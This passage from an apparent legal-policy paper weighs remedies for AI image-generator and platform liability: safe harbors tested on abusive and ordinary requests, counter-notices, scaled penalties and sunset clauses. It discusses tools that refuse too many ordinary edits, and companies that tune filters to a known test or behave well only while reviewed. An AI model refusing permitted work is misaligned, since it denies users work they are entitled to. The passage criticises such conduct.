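Better drafting cannot stop users from moving to another tool, or spare a company the legal fees of a case it would win. It can do more about companies' incentives to refuse too many requests, ignore warning signs or take precautions that help nobody.

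A safe harbor for tested precautions would give companies the credit for safeguards that strict liability does not. In the spending example, a clear standard at the right level led the company to choose the right amount of care. Copyright's safe harbor is less encouraging, because it gives hosts little reason to resist mistaken complaints. A safe harbor for image generators should therefore require testing on harmless requests as well as abusive ones. It might protect a company whose tool blocks 99 percent of nudification attempts and refuses no more than 1 percent of ordinary edits. The company could still tune its filter to the test and neglect everything else, so the tester would need to use requests the company had not seen. Large companies might also lobby for a test that their smaller competitors could not afford.

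A counter-notice process would help people whose lawful posts are removed, and would partly offset the Take It Down Act's protection for good-faith removals. There is little evidence from copyright that it would work, since Urban and colleagues found no counter-notices in either of their samples. A simpler form without a sworn statement might attract more. But an abuser could use it too, so a platform should keep an intimate image down while someone reviews the dispute. A platform could also technically comply while hiding the form, as Facebook did with its NetzDG complaint form, or rejecting every request. Chatbot users would benefit less, because having someone review an appeal against a refused photo edit could easily cost more than the company earns from the edit.

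Scaling penalties to how much care a company took would address the cliff in the spending example, where a company that falls slightly short of the standard pays for all the harm. Suppose the company pays only for the extra harm its shortfall caused, and the court always sets the standard at a whole number of millions. Under the slightly uncertain standard, the company's cheapest choice is then to spend $3 million instead of $4 million.

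Calfee and Craswell show that companies never take too much care under such a rule, but may take too little because they might escape liability. If a company at the right level of care has a 50 percent chance of liability, doubling the penalty corrects the shortfall. But doubling a penalty that already covers all the harm would lead to too much care.

Germany's experience with NetzDG, which penalized only systematic failures, is at least consistent with the theory. With a scaled penalty, though, a regulator has to work out how much care a company took, usually from the company's own records. A company could exaggerate its precautions or treat small fines as a cost of business. Minnesota's penalty of "up to" $500,000 lets a judge consider precautions but does not require it.

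Requiring an evaluation and setting an expiry date would make it easier to learn whether a law works and to end it if it doesn't. GAO found after three years that prosecutors had hardly used FOSTA, but the law had no expiry date, so Congress did not have to respond. No study has compared narrow liability rules that expire with rules that don't. Reporting alone is easy to manipulate, as Facebook's incomplete NetzDG count showed. An evaluator would need figures from before the law took effect and direct access to the product to send its own test requests.

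A company could still behave unusually well during the review and relax once the legislature renewed the law. An expiry date also gives the company a reason to wait. If a law might lapse after three years, disabling photo editing in one state for that long could cost less than building a filter that works.
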